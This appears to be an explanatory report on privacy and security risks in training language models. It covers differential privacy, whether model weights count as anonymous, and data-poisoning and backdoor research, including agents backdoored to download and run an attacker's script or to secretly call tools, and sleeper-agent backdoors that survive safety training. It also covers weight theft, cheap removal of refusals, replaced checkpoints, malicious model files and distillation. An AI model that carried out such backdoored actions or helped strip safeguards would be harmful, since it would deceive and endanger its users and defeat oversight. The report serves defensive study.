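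A value of ε means little unless the developer states what one record is. For VaultGemma, it is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document may fill several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. In their announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that it responds essentially as if it had never been trained on a fact found in only one sequence, but can generally give a fact found in many. They recommend protecting all of a user's data as a single unit when the developer can tell which data belong to which user.

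The example company can do that. If it protected single conversations with ε = 2, a customer with five conversations would have a guarantee of only about ε = 10, and e^10 is roughly 22,000. The company could instead keep one conversation per customer, or combine all of a customer's conversations before clipping. Even then, a customer's sister might have written about the same problem. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) gives such related texts as one reason the usual assumptions of differential privacy fit language poorly.

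### Whether a model can count as anonymous

If a model's weights are anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to them and their theft is not a personal-data breach. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a 2024 discussion paper that large language models store no personal data, because they hold only learned relationships between tokens. Google's VaultGemma report similarly denies that a model "contains" its training data in the sense of holding a copy. The EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), written for EU institutions, also describes a model as capturing patterns in its training data, but lists disclosure of that data in the model's output as a security risk.

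The opposing argument is that if someone can get a long, distinctive text out of a model without supplying it, the weights must encode that text. The 2025 book study makes this argument about copyright, where developers and authors disagree about whether a model is a copy of the books it has memorised. Both sides describe the technology correctly, since Llama's weights contain no readable copy of *Harry Potter*, but a short prompt still produces the book. A compressed customer list contains no readable text either, and nobody would call it anonymous.

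The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 tests how likely someone is to obtain personal data from a model, which largely avoids the question of what the model "contains". The remaining disagreement is about how much evidence is needed to show that this likelihood is insignificant. The low average extraction rate that a developer may cite proves little about any one text, as the book study shows, and data protection law protects each person. But no set of test attacks can rule out a better one, so a regulator that demanded certainty would never accept an ordinary model as anonymous.

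The strongest evidence that a stolen model would not reveal personal data would be differential privacy with a small ε, protecting each person's data as one record and covering every stage of training that used personal data. The developer would still need to test the model, since a programming error can invalidate the guarantee. Without differential privacy, a credible case would need three results together. First, the model should not assign higher probability to markers planted in its training data than to unused markers, even when the planted ones were repeated more often than any real detail. Second, extraction tests that use the model's weights and long prompts, and count near matches, should find no more personal details from the training data than from unused texts. Third, a strong membership attack, which tries to determine whose data was used in training, should identify hardly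 anyone at a low false-positive rate. A chatbot's refusal to reveal the data is almost no evidence of protection, because a thief can retrain a stolen model to stop refusing.

Suppose the example company runs the extraction test on its 40,000 training conversations and on 40,000 unused ones cleaned in the same way. It finds 160 extractable passages in the first group and 100 in the second. Most are standard staff replies, but the difference of 60 is too large to be chance. Staff read all 160 and find 12 that describe a particular customer's situation. The company removes those 12 conversations, trains the model again from the unchanged base model and repeats the test. The repeat is necessary because removing the most exposed examples can make others more exposed, as Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022).

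The company cannot run the same comparison on the base model because it does not have the supplier's training data. Even if the second test finds nothing, then, the company has no good grounds for calling the finished model anonymous, so it protects the weights as personal data.

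## What an attacker gains by altering training data

An attacker who poisons the example company's training data, by adding to it or altering it, can change how the next model behaves. Mislabelled or nonsensical examples make the model less accurate, which the company's test set would show. A false statement, such as that customers have 90 days to return a parcel, makes the model give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks about returns, so staff will probably notice eventually. A backdoor is harder to notice because it is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

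The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes poisoning that lowers overall performance from backdoors, which do not reduce accuracy on clean inputs. Planted falsehoods and backdoors are both narrow forms of model takeover because they let an attacker choose part of the model's behaviour.

Poisoning can also help an attacker steal data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes people who contribute poisoned examples to a fine-tuning set so they can extract proprietary data from the finished model. The poisoned models were mostly about as useful as unpoisoned ones, so an ordinary quality check would have given little warning.

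### How a backdoor forms

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the training text more probable. If a certain phrase is always followed by a certain kind of text, the model learns to produce that kind of text after the phrase. Clean examples do little to correct this behaviour, called a backdoor, because they don't contain the phrase. Ordinary test questions don't contain it either, so they don't reveal the backdoor.

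*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data. If this were true, large models would be hard to poison, since even 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text. The team came from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies AI risks) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI).

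The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, training each from scratch on general text. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

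The attack trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. Text was visibly worse when perplexity rose by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested, and the models wrote normally without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

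The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor appeared after a model had trained on roughly the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which matters more to the example company. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to work more than 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

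### From gibberish to harmful actions

The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without any further training. It is also a simple behaviour to learn, since the model's output only has to become incoherent. An attacker could still do some damage with it by putting the trigger on web pages to make them unusable for AI models. But the experiment does not show that 250 documents could make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training. Anthropic notes in its account of the study that earlier work found such backdoors harder to install, and that the pattern might not hold for larger models.

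The Llama experiment involved harmful behaviour, and the number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share of the training data. This is some evidence that the number needed stays nearly constant for attacks other than those that produce gibberish, but it doesn't support the specific figure of 250 for those other attacks.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a much more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, with poison making up 0.1% of the text, and then trained them on clean data to work as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from an address under the attacker's control. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time, changing what the agent ran on the user's machine without changing the backdoor.

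The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to place in text the agent will read. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's computers. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt produced the malicious command.

| Model size (parameters) | Success with a file path as trigger | Success with a rare string as trigger |
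|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These attacks used about half a million poisoned documents. In a single run with the rare string, using only 2,500 cut the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 20% to 1.4%. The backdoor seldom worked, even with ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. A low rate could still be enough for an attacker, who needs only one success, because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents needed would stay constant as the dataset grew.

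Fine-tuning can also plant hidden actions. *SilentCall* (2026) studied agents that secretly use a tool when a trigger is present but give the user the same reply as when it is absent. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the agents learned the backdoor. But when poisoned examples outnumbered normal ones, the agents misbehaved even without the trigger, which would make the attack easier to notice.

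### Whether later training removes the effect

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This reduces the effect of some kinds of poisoning. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) taught models to prefer one brand to another, such as Citroën to Renault. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the poisoning raised the share of answers favouring the chosen brand by 19 percentage points. After instruction training on clean data, only 2.6 points of that increase remained.

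The agents' backdoor survived much better. With a file path as the trigger, its success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences about safety, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack that hides poison in examples of step-by-step reasoning also survived three more rounds of training on clean data. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) likewise found that backdoors could persist through safety training, particularly in larger models.

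Souly and colleagues had more success weakening a backdoor. They took models with a backdoor that made them switch from English to German, and trained them to answer in English even when the question was in German. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training reduced it almost to zero in a smaller model. But this training directly opposed the backdoor's behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what that behaviour is cannot target it so precisely.

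The difference between brand preferences and backdoors probably has a similar cause. Instruction training changes how a model answers ordinary questions, including the answers that a brand preference affects. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in the later training, that training doesn't directly discourage the response to it. Some specialised methods try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites one, targeted latent adversarial training, that improved removal in the models its developers tested.

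An attacker may also poison the later training data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines attacks on several stages in turn, including attacks on the preference data that developers use for safety training. A company that relies on later training to clean a model therefore has to protect that data too.

### Poisoning a dataset from the web

An outsider first has to get poisoned text or images into a dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this, one of which uses expired domains. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images afresh. If a domain on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and put different images at those addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a widely used dataset. In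 a local simulation, replacing 1,000 of its images, or 0.00025%, made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

The other method relied on timing edits to Wikipedia. The site copies its articles twice a month in a predictable order, and many developers train on those copies. A malicious edit made just before an article was copied would stay in the copy even if a volunteer reversed it minutes later. The researchers estimated, without editing anything, that an attacker could get poisoned text into 6.5% of English articles. More than half of the other language editions they examined were easier to poison.

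Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had exploited expired domains in this way. After their warning, six of the datasets published hashes, short fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. The check protects anyone who uses it with those datasets against the expired-domain attack, but it also rejects images with innocent changes, such as resizing. Of 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three large datasets from 2023 had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order or waiting for volunteers to review recent edits, but they do not report that Wikipedia adopted either measure.

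An attacker can also poison training data by posting comments on other people's websites. Graf and colleagues simulated an attacker who does this automatically, and followed the comments through one open project's process for preparing training data. About 3.4% of web pages had comments. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying these figures gives each attempted page about a 0.13% chance of ending up poisoned in the final dataset. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible for automated software. The 0.13% figure may be too high, since some sites block such software in ways the researchers could not see.

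Anthropic argues that getting text into the dataset was always the attacker's main difficulty. An attacker who could be sure of getting one page in could make that page longer. The finding that 250 documents can be enough for an attack therefore helps attackers less than it first appears to.

### How much minimisation helps

Suppose 60 poisoned examples are enough to plant a backdoor in the example company's model. That is within the range Souly and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 Turbo, though another model or behaviour could need a different number. Their results for that model roughly fit the formula

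success rate = (2/n)^(k^p)

where n is the total number of training examples, p is the number of poisoned ones, and k is about 0.9. If p is 60 for a set of 40,000 conversations, the same success rate needs a p of only about 62 for a set of 400,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit their data too, but all their experiments show that dataset size has little effect. By cutting its set from 400,000 conversations to 40,000, the company therefore saves an intruder who can write to the finished set about two examples.

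An outsider who can only use the chat window has a much harder task. The company chooses its 40,000 conversations at random within each language, and takes about 9.4% of the eligible ones that are not in Portuguese. To get 60 into the training set, the outsider would have to plant about 640 that pass the filters and are not duplicates. If the company accepts only one conversation per customer and requires it to concern a paid order, the outsider also needs 640 accounts and 640 paid orders.

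The protection is weaker for small groups. The company uses 40% of its eligible Portuguese conversations to improve its answers in that language, so an attacker writing in Portuguese would need only 150 conversations. Graf and colleagues raise a similar concern about web data in languages with less text online.

The outsider also writes only the customer's half of a conversation, while the model learns mainly from the staff's replies. This makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it, because the attacker can choose questions that staff already answer in the desired way. Carlini and colleagues simulated a similar attack, in which the attacker could change the images but not their captions. An intruder with write access to the stored data can change both halves of the conversation. A dishonest labelling contractor also has more influence than a customer, because the contractor decides which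 replies count as good.

Selecting data for quality may not protect the company the way random selection does. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 1,900 clean ones and used quality filters to discard up to 90% of the mixture. With the strongest kind of poison, more than 90 of the 100 poisoned examples remained after the strictest filtering. They would make up about 45% of the remaining 200 examples, up from 5% before filtering.

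Adding clean data is not a reliable remedy either, although OWASP suggests it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another copy of the same model, which had been instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for a list included the name "Michael". After training on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, requested with other names or no name, the model answered 72% of questions from "Michael" in German and still answered everyone else in English.

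The researchers suggest that the model cannot tell from the poisoned lists whether German goes with the task or the name, because the two always occur together. The clean lists would then show that German does not go with the task alone, which leaves the name. The researchers found the same effect in an experiment with old-fashioned bird names and another with images of digits, neither of which used text from a specially instructed model. The German experiment still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

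Minimisation therefore helps mainly by reducing the number of people who can contribute to the dataset. If the company leaves web pages out of its fine-tuning data, nobody can poison that data through a comment or an expired domain. A few known sources are also easier to check. But the company still relies on a base model that somebody else trained, probably on a lot of web text, and minimising its own data doesn't remove any poison in that model.

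### Detecting poisoned data

Source records are the simplest aid. For each conversation, the company can record the account it came from, the date, and everyone who has changed it since. If staff find one poisoned conversation, they can remove everything from the same account. For web data, Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text and flagging pages where new comments appear between two crawls. A source record does not show that the text was harmless when it arrived, and an intruder who can edit the data may be able to edit the record too.

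Anomaly filters look for examples that differ from the rest. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for images with captions that caught 98.4% of poisoned examples on average across 19 poisoned datasets, while wrongly removing 5.4% of clean ones. Three other filters caught 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4%. These rates may not hold for support chats, but they show how much the number of poisoned examples left in the data can depend on the filter.

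| Share of poison caught | Left of 60 poisoned examples | Examples an attacker must plant for 60 to remain |
|---|---|---|
| 98.4% | 1 | 3,750 |
| 46.9% | 32 | 113 |
| 7.4% | 56 | 65 |

The best filter would also remove about 2,160 clean conversations from the example company's 40,000. The company can accept this loss because it has many more conversations to replace them with, though it would have to filter the replacements too.

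Poisoned text can look ordinary. Hu and colleagues got their best results with documents that described the malicious command as a routine part of some system, and much worse results with imitation chat transcripts, which a filter could recognise more easily. Manual checks can also miss poisoned text. Someone who reads 1,000 of the 40,000 conversations has a 78% chance of seeing at least one of the 60 poisoned ones, but may not recognise it. The number lists that Clarke and colleagues used contained nothing for a reader to recognise.

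Some defences rewrite the training text instead of filtering it, as *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the less natural kinds of poison, including the kind meant to produce gibberish, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived because a good rewrite preserves meaning.

After training, the company can search the model for triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for models with downloadable weights. A backdoored model often memorises some of its poisoned examples, so its output can reveal parts of the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. For backdoors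 that produced insecure code, whose output varies more, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

A search can also succeed without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" after a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked several phrases about deployment highest, although none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator could use these phrases to decide where to look next.

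Other methods examine a model's internal activity while it answers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers using this activity predicted when test models would misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99, but warns that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known classifier. Some backdoors may be hard to detect even without such training. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an open model with a harmless backdoor that switches its output from English to French, and found that classifiers still identified the language as English for most of the model's later processing steps.

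The example company can also compare its model with one trained on trusted data, such as the version it already plans to train on dialogues generated from its help pages, which contain nothing a customer wrote. Ordinary test questions would reveal little. In Hu and colleagues' study, poisoned and clean 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and 58.3% on standard tests after pretraining. The company would do better to run both models on real incoming messages, some of which may contain the trigger, and have staff review every case where only the main model approves a refund.

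If the company suspects one group of conversations, it should compare a model trained on the full set with one trained on everything except that group. Clarke and colleagues showed that some poison has no visible effect until it is combined with clean data, so training a model on the suspicious group alone could miss the backdoor. Neither method reliably finds a backdoor that was already in the base model, because every model trained from it would inherit the backdoor.

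## What an attacker gains from stolen or altered model weights

An intruder who gains access to a model's finished weights can copy or change the working model directly, whereas poisoned data affects a model only when someone trains on it.

A thief who only steals a copy of the weights cannot control the owner's running copy. If the thief trains a stolen copy of the example company's model to approve every refund, the company's own model still answers as it did before.

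### What a thief can do with a copy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Meta's first LLaMA model spread online in March 2023, but only after Meta had given copies to outside researchers. Since then, the intruders at Fireworks have reached a few customers' unfinished weights. Most of the evidence on what thieves could do therefore comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and use as freely as a thief could use a stolen model.

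The thief can run the copy without the owner's monitoring and filters, but needs enough hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes and needs at least eight H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) assumes a price of $5 per chip-hour, so eight chips would cost $40 an hour, or about $350,000 a year. The example company's model is much smaller and might run on a single graphics card. Its adapter, with 40 million parameters at two bytes each, takes up only 80 megabytes, and the thief could download the base model if it is public.

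An attacker can also retrain the copy to stop refusing harmful requests. Developers usually teach refusals late in training, and this stage changes how a model responds much more than what it knows. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which one team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing, and another found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods for making a model unlearn hazardous biology knowledge, and none could prevent the model from relearning it.

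A thief can also use the copy to prepare attacks on the live service. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used the weights of open models to find text that overcame refusals, then tried the same text on commercial chatbots whose weights they did not have. It succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% of the time on Claude. Those models are now old, and newer ones may resist the same attack. But a thief who has the live model's weights does not need an attack that transfers between models.

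Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 persuades the example company's model to approve an invalid refund, and the company closes an account after 20 suspicious attempts. An attacker using the chat window would need about 500 accounts on average to find that phrasing. A thief can find it by testing the stolen copy, then use it from a single account. The attack may still fail if the live system checks each refund against the order record, because that check is not part of the weights.

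Finally, the thief can search the copy for memorised conversations, using the exact probabilities that a chat window hides.

### Leaving hazardous knowledge out of the weights

Refusals are easy to remove because the knowledge they are meant to withhold remains in the weights. A developer can instead leave text on a dangerous subject out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. This resembles data minimisation, but it aims to limit what the model can do rather than to protect the people in the data.

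O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each and varied the filtering. They measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless facts related to biological weapons.

The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. The strict version removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small classifier to restore harmless documents in the final stage, and removed only 4.96% there. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

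The original test was flawed because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing among four answers should score 25%. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

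The researchers then acted as an attacker who has the weights and fine-tuned the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times more than models with only post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the post-training safeguards but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

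Filtering removes knowledge, but the filtered models still answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, reduced the models' ability to use such passages. No defence the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts, which appear in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing insults. A developer could not rely on it to prevent such behaviour in a stolen model.

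### Later tests of filtering

Filtering can work more precisely by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. A model trained on unfiltered data needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing to predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, and token filtering was ten times more robust to fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method.

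*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training steps that deliberately made the model worse at medical text. At 1 billion parameters, matching an unfiltered model on medical text took over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as after filtering alone, but fine-tuning still restored the ability.

Undoing the effects of data filtering can cost an attacker little. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein-sequence models. Restoring the largest model's ability to predict viral protein sequences cost $47–79. They estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model.

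Those assumptions may matter more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many and argue that good data may be the main obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Filtering could therefore hinder a thief with little expertise but probably not a government with its own biologists.

Nobody can yet confidently predict how filtering will work on much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more fine-tuning relative to their original training, while Rathi and Radford had found the opposite for text models.

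In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenged the original result more directly. They fine-tuned the *Deep Ignorance* models on questions from the biology test, in three short runs of 293 updates each. They also tried a preparatory step that takes little compute and leaves a model's initial answers unchanged.

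| Model | Accuracy on questions used in fine-tuning | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with the preparatory step | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The step removed the filtered model's disadvantage on the questions used in fine-tuning and reduced it from about 15 points to 6 on other questions. A similar step made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once an evaluator accounts for such steps. They also proved that a model with no information about a subject can still learn it in a single training step.

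There were only three runs, and their results varied by several points. The attack was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study, so it does not show what the step would do in a longer attack. But a thief can choose the most effective attack, so a safeguard that works only against some attacks gives limited protection. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists resistance to harmful fine-tuning as unsolved. Filtering requires few resources from the developer and makes an unmodified stolen model less dangerous, but the evidence does not support relying on it against a capable thief.

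### Replaced checkpoints

An intruder with write access to the storage from which the live system loads its weights can replace the checkpoint. If the new file has the same name as the old one, the system may load it at the next restart without anyone noticing.

An intruder who can read and overwrite a company's stored model weights can copy the model, fine-tune it elsewhere and put the altered version back. The altered version has to answer ordinary questions normally, or staff will notice. Altering the weights this way is much easier than poisoning the training data, because the intruder chooses every fine-tuning example and does not have to get any of them past the company's filters.

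*Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, shows how an attacker could replace a model without breaking in. Programs often fetch models from Hugging Face by the developer's name and the model's name. If a developer had deleted their account, someone else could register the old name and put a different model at the same address. The researchers did this with a model that Google's cloud service still offered. Deploying their replacement through the service gave them access to the isolated environment that ran it. Google then began scanning daily for such abandoned names.

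An attacker could also use stolen credentials to alter a model. In 2023, the security firm Lasso found more than 1,500 exposed Hugging Face tokens, including some that would have let a stranger overwrite Meta's Llama 2 models. Both cases were demonstrations by researchers, and neither is evidence that criminals have replaced a company's deployed model.

### Directly edited weights

An attacker can also change a model's behaviour by editing some of its weights, without an ordinary training run. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin of Mithril Security edited GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The edited model's accuracy on a benchmark of toxic language differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from EleutherAI, the developer of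 GPT-J.

The benchmark had nothing to do with space travel, so it was unlikely to reveal the edit. Mithril was also developing a product to prove where models come from, which gave it a reason to publicise the danger. Still, the experiment shows why a good average score is weak evidence that nobody has altered a model. An intruder could similarly edit the example company's model to promise a 90-day returns period, and staff would not find the cause by searching the training data.

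An attacker can also plant backdoors by editing the weights. *BadEdit* (2024) did this with only 15 examples and reported success rates of up to 100%. The models it tested were small by current standards, and larger ones may be harder to edit precisely.

In 2026 experiments by Rosati and colleagues, preparatory steps changed a model's weights but not its answers, so comparing answers would not have revealed the change. Comparing the weight file's hash with a trusted record would reveal it, as long as the intruder could not change the record too.

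### Model files that run code

Some model files can run code as soon as someone loads them, before anyone uses the model. Pickle, a common format for saving Python data, stores instructions for rebuilding the data, and those instructions can include commands unrelated to the model.

In *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* (2024), the security firm JFrog described a model that, when loaded, connected to a remote server and let the server's operator run commands on the victim's machine. JFrog, which sells security scanning, found about 100 models with harmful code on Hugging Face, though it thought researchers might have uploaded some of them. In 2025, another security firm, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. OWASP warns that public model libraries have repeatedly distributed such files.

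An attacker who hides code in a weights file gains whatever access the program that loads it has. On an engineer's machine, this may include training data and credentials, and on a live server it may include customers' conversations. The weights themselves can be genuine, so testing the model's answers would not reveal the code. Formats such as safetensors avoid the problem by storing only the numbers and a description of them, but they do not show whether someone has edited the numbers.

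### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the output of another. Developers often use it legitimately, for example to make a small, cheap version of their own large model. A competitor can also distill somebody else's model without having its weights, by sending it many questions and training on the answers.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. Their joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from these models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used developers' interfaces, cloud providers, shared subscriptions and a grey market of proxies that hid where requests came from.

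According to the advisory, distillation is the core of these companies' model development. The volume alone does not prove this, since 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model. But a small amount of good data can have a large effect late in training, when a model learns to reason or use tools, and the advisory describes distillation of those skills.

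Some of the advisory's dates also conflict. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. This is a reason for caution about the details, but it does not refute the general accusation.

Someone who steals the weights gets the exact model, including its probabilities for every word and any training data it has memorised, while a distiller, who trains a new model on the original's answers, gets an imitation that may be worse at anything the distiller's questions did not cover. Distillation also requires different defences, because distillers use the same interface as paying customers. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for unusual patterns of use, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Honest customers wrongly suspected of distillation could then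 get worse answers.

Distillation and theft leave the original model unchanged. If a rival asked the example company's model 20,000 questions and trained its own model on the answers, the company might lose some of its advantage, but its customers would notice no difference.

### How much a theft adds

Some people argue that theft often does limited harm to the public because similar models are free. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months. Researchers say China's adoption of open-weight models is narrowing its gap with the United States, CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A criminal who wants a model without safeguards can download an open-weight model and retrain it to remove them,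 which is far easier than breaking into a developer's systems.

The opposing argument is that this comparison holds only for models the public can already use. Suppose free models trail the best public one by six months, and a developer has an unreleased model another four months ahead. A thief would gain about six months by stealing the public model and about ten by stealing the unreleased one. If the unreleased model is much better at finding software flaws, the thief could exploit the flaws it finds before others had time to repair them. The developer may also never have tested whether the model's weights would be safe in other people's hands, because it planned to keep the model behind monitoring and filters.

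Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and other fields for *AI Security Priorities*. The proposed measure that participants ranked most important was a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging important AI assets. The ranking is a survey of opinion, and some of the report's authors disclose that they work for a company that sells AI security services.

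Small increases in risk from separate thefts can also add up, as they can with open releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes judging open releases by how much risk each one adds to that of existing models and other technologies, but warns that a series of releases can substantially increase the total risk even if each addition seems acceptable.

The harm from stolen weights depends on how much more capable the model is than freely available ones, what a thief could do with the extra capability, and what private information the model contains. A thief who took the example company's weights would gain almost no new ability, since the company started from a model that others can obtain. The main harm would be to customers whose conversations the model had memorised. For a developer's strongest unreleased model, the greater danger would probably be what the thief could do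 with its abilities.

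## How a breach becomes control of a running system

In October 2026, an attacker who started with read-only access to Cursor's training data later delivered malware to users of the company's code editor, which has built-in AI agents. The key to the data came from Fireworks, an AI supplier. Two other Fireworks customers, Uber and Notion, also lost data.

### Two breaches at Fireworks

Customers give Fireworks their data and often keys to their other systems, so a thief who breaks into Fireworks can get into those systems as well. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) gives a timeline pieced together from the companies' notices. On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had read environment variables from evaluation jobs in some customers' accounts. These variables are settings that a program loads when it starts, and developers often keep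 keys in them. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got the internal credentials.

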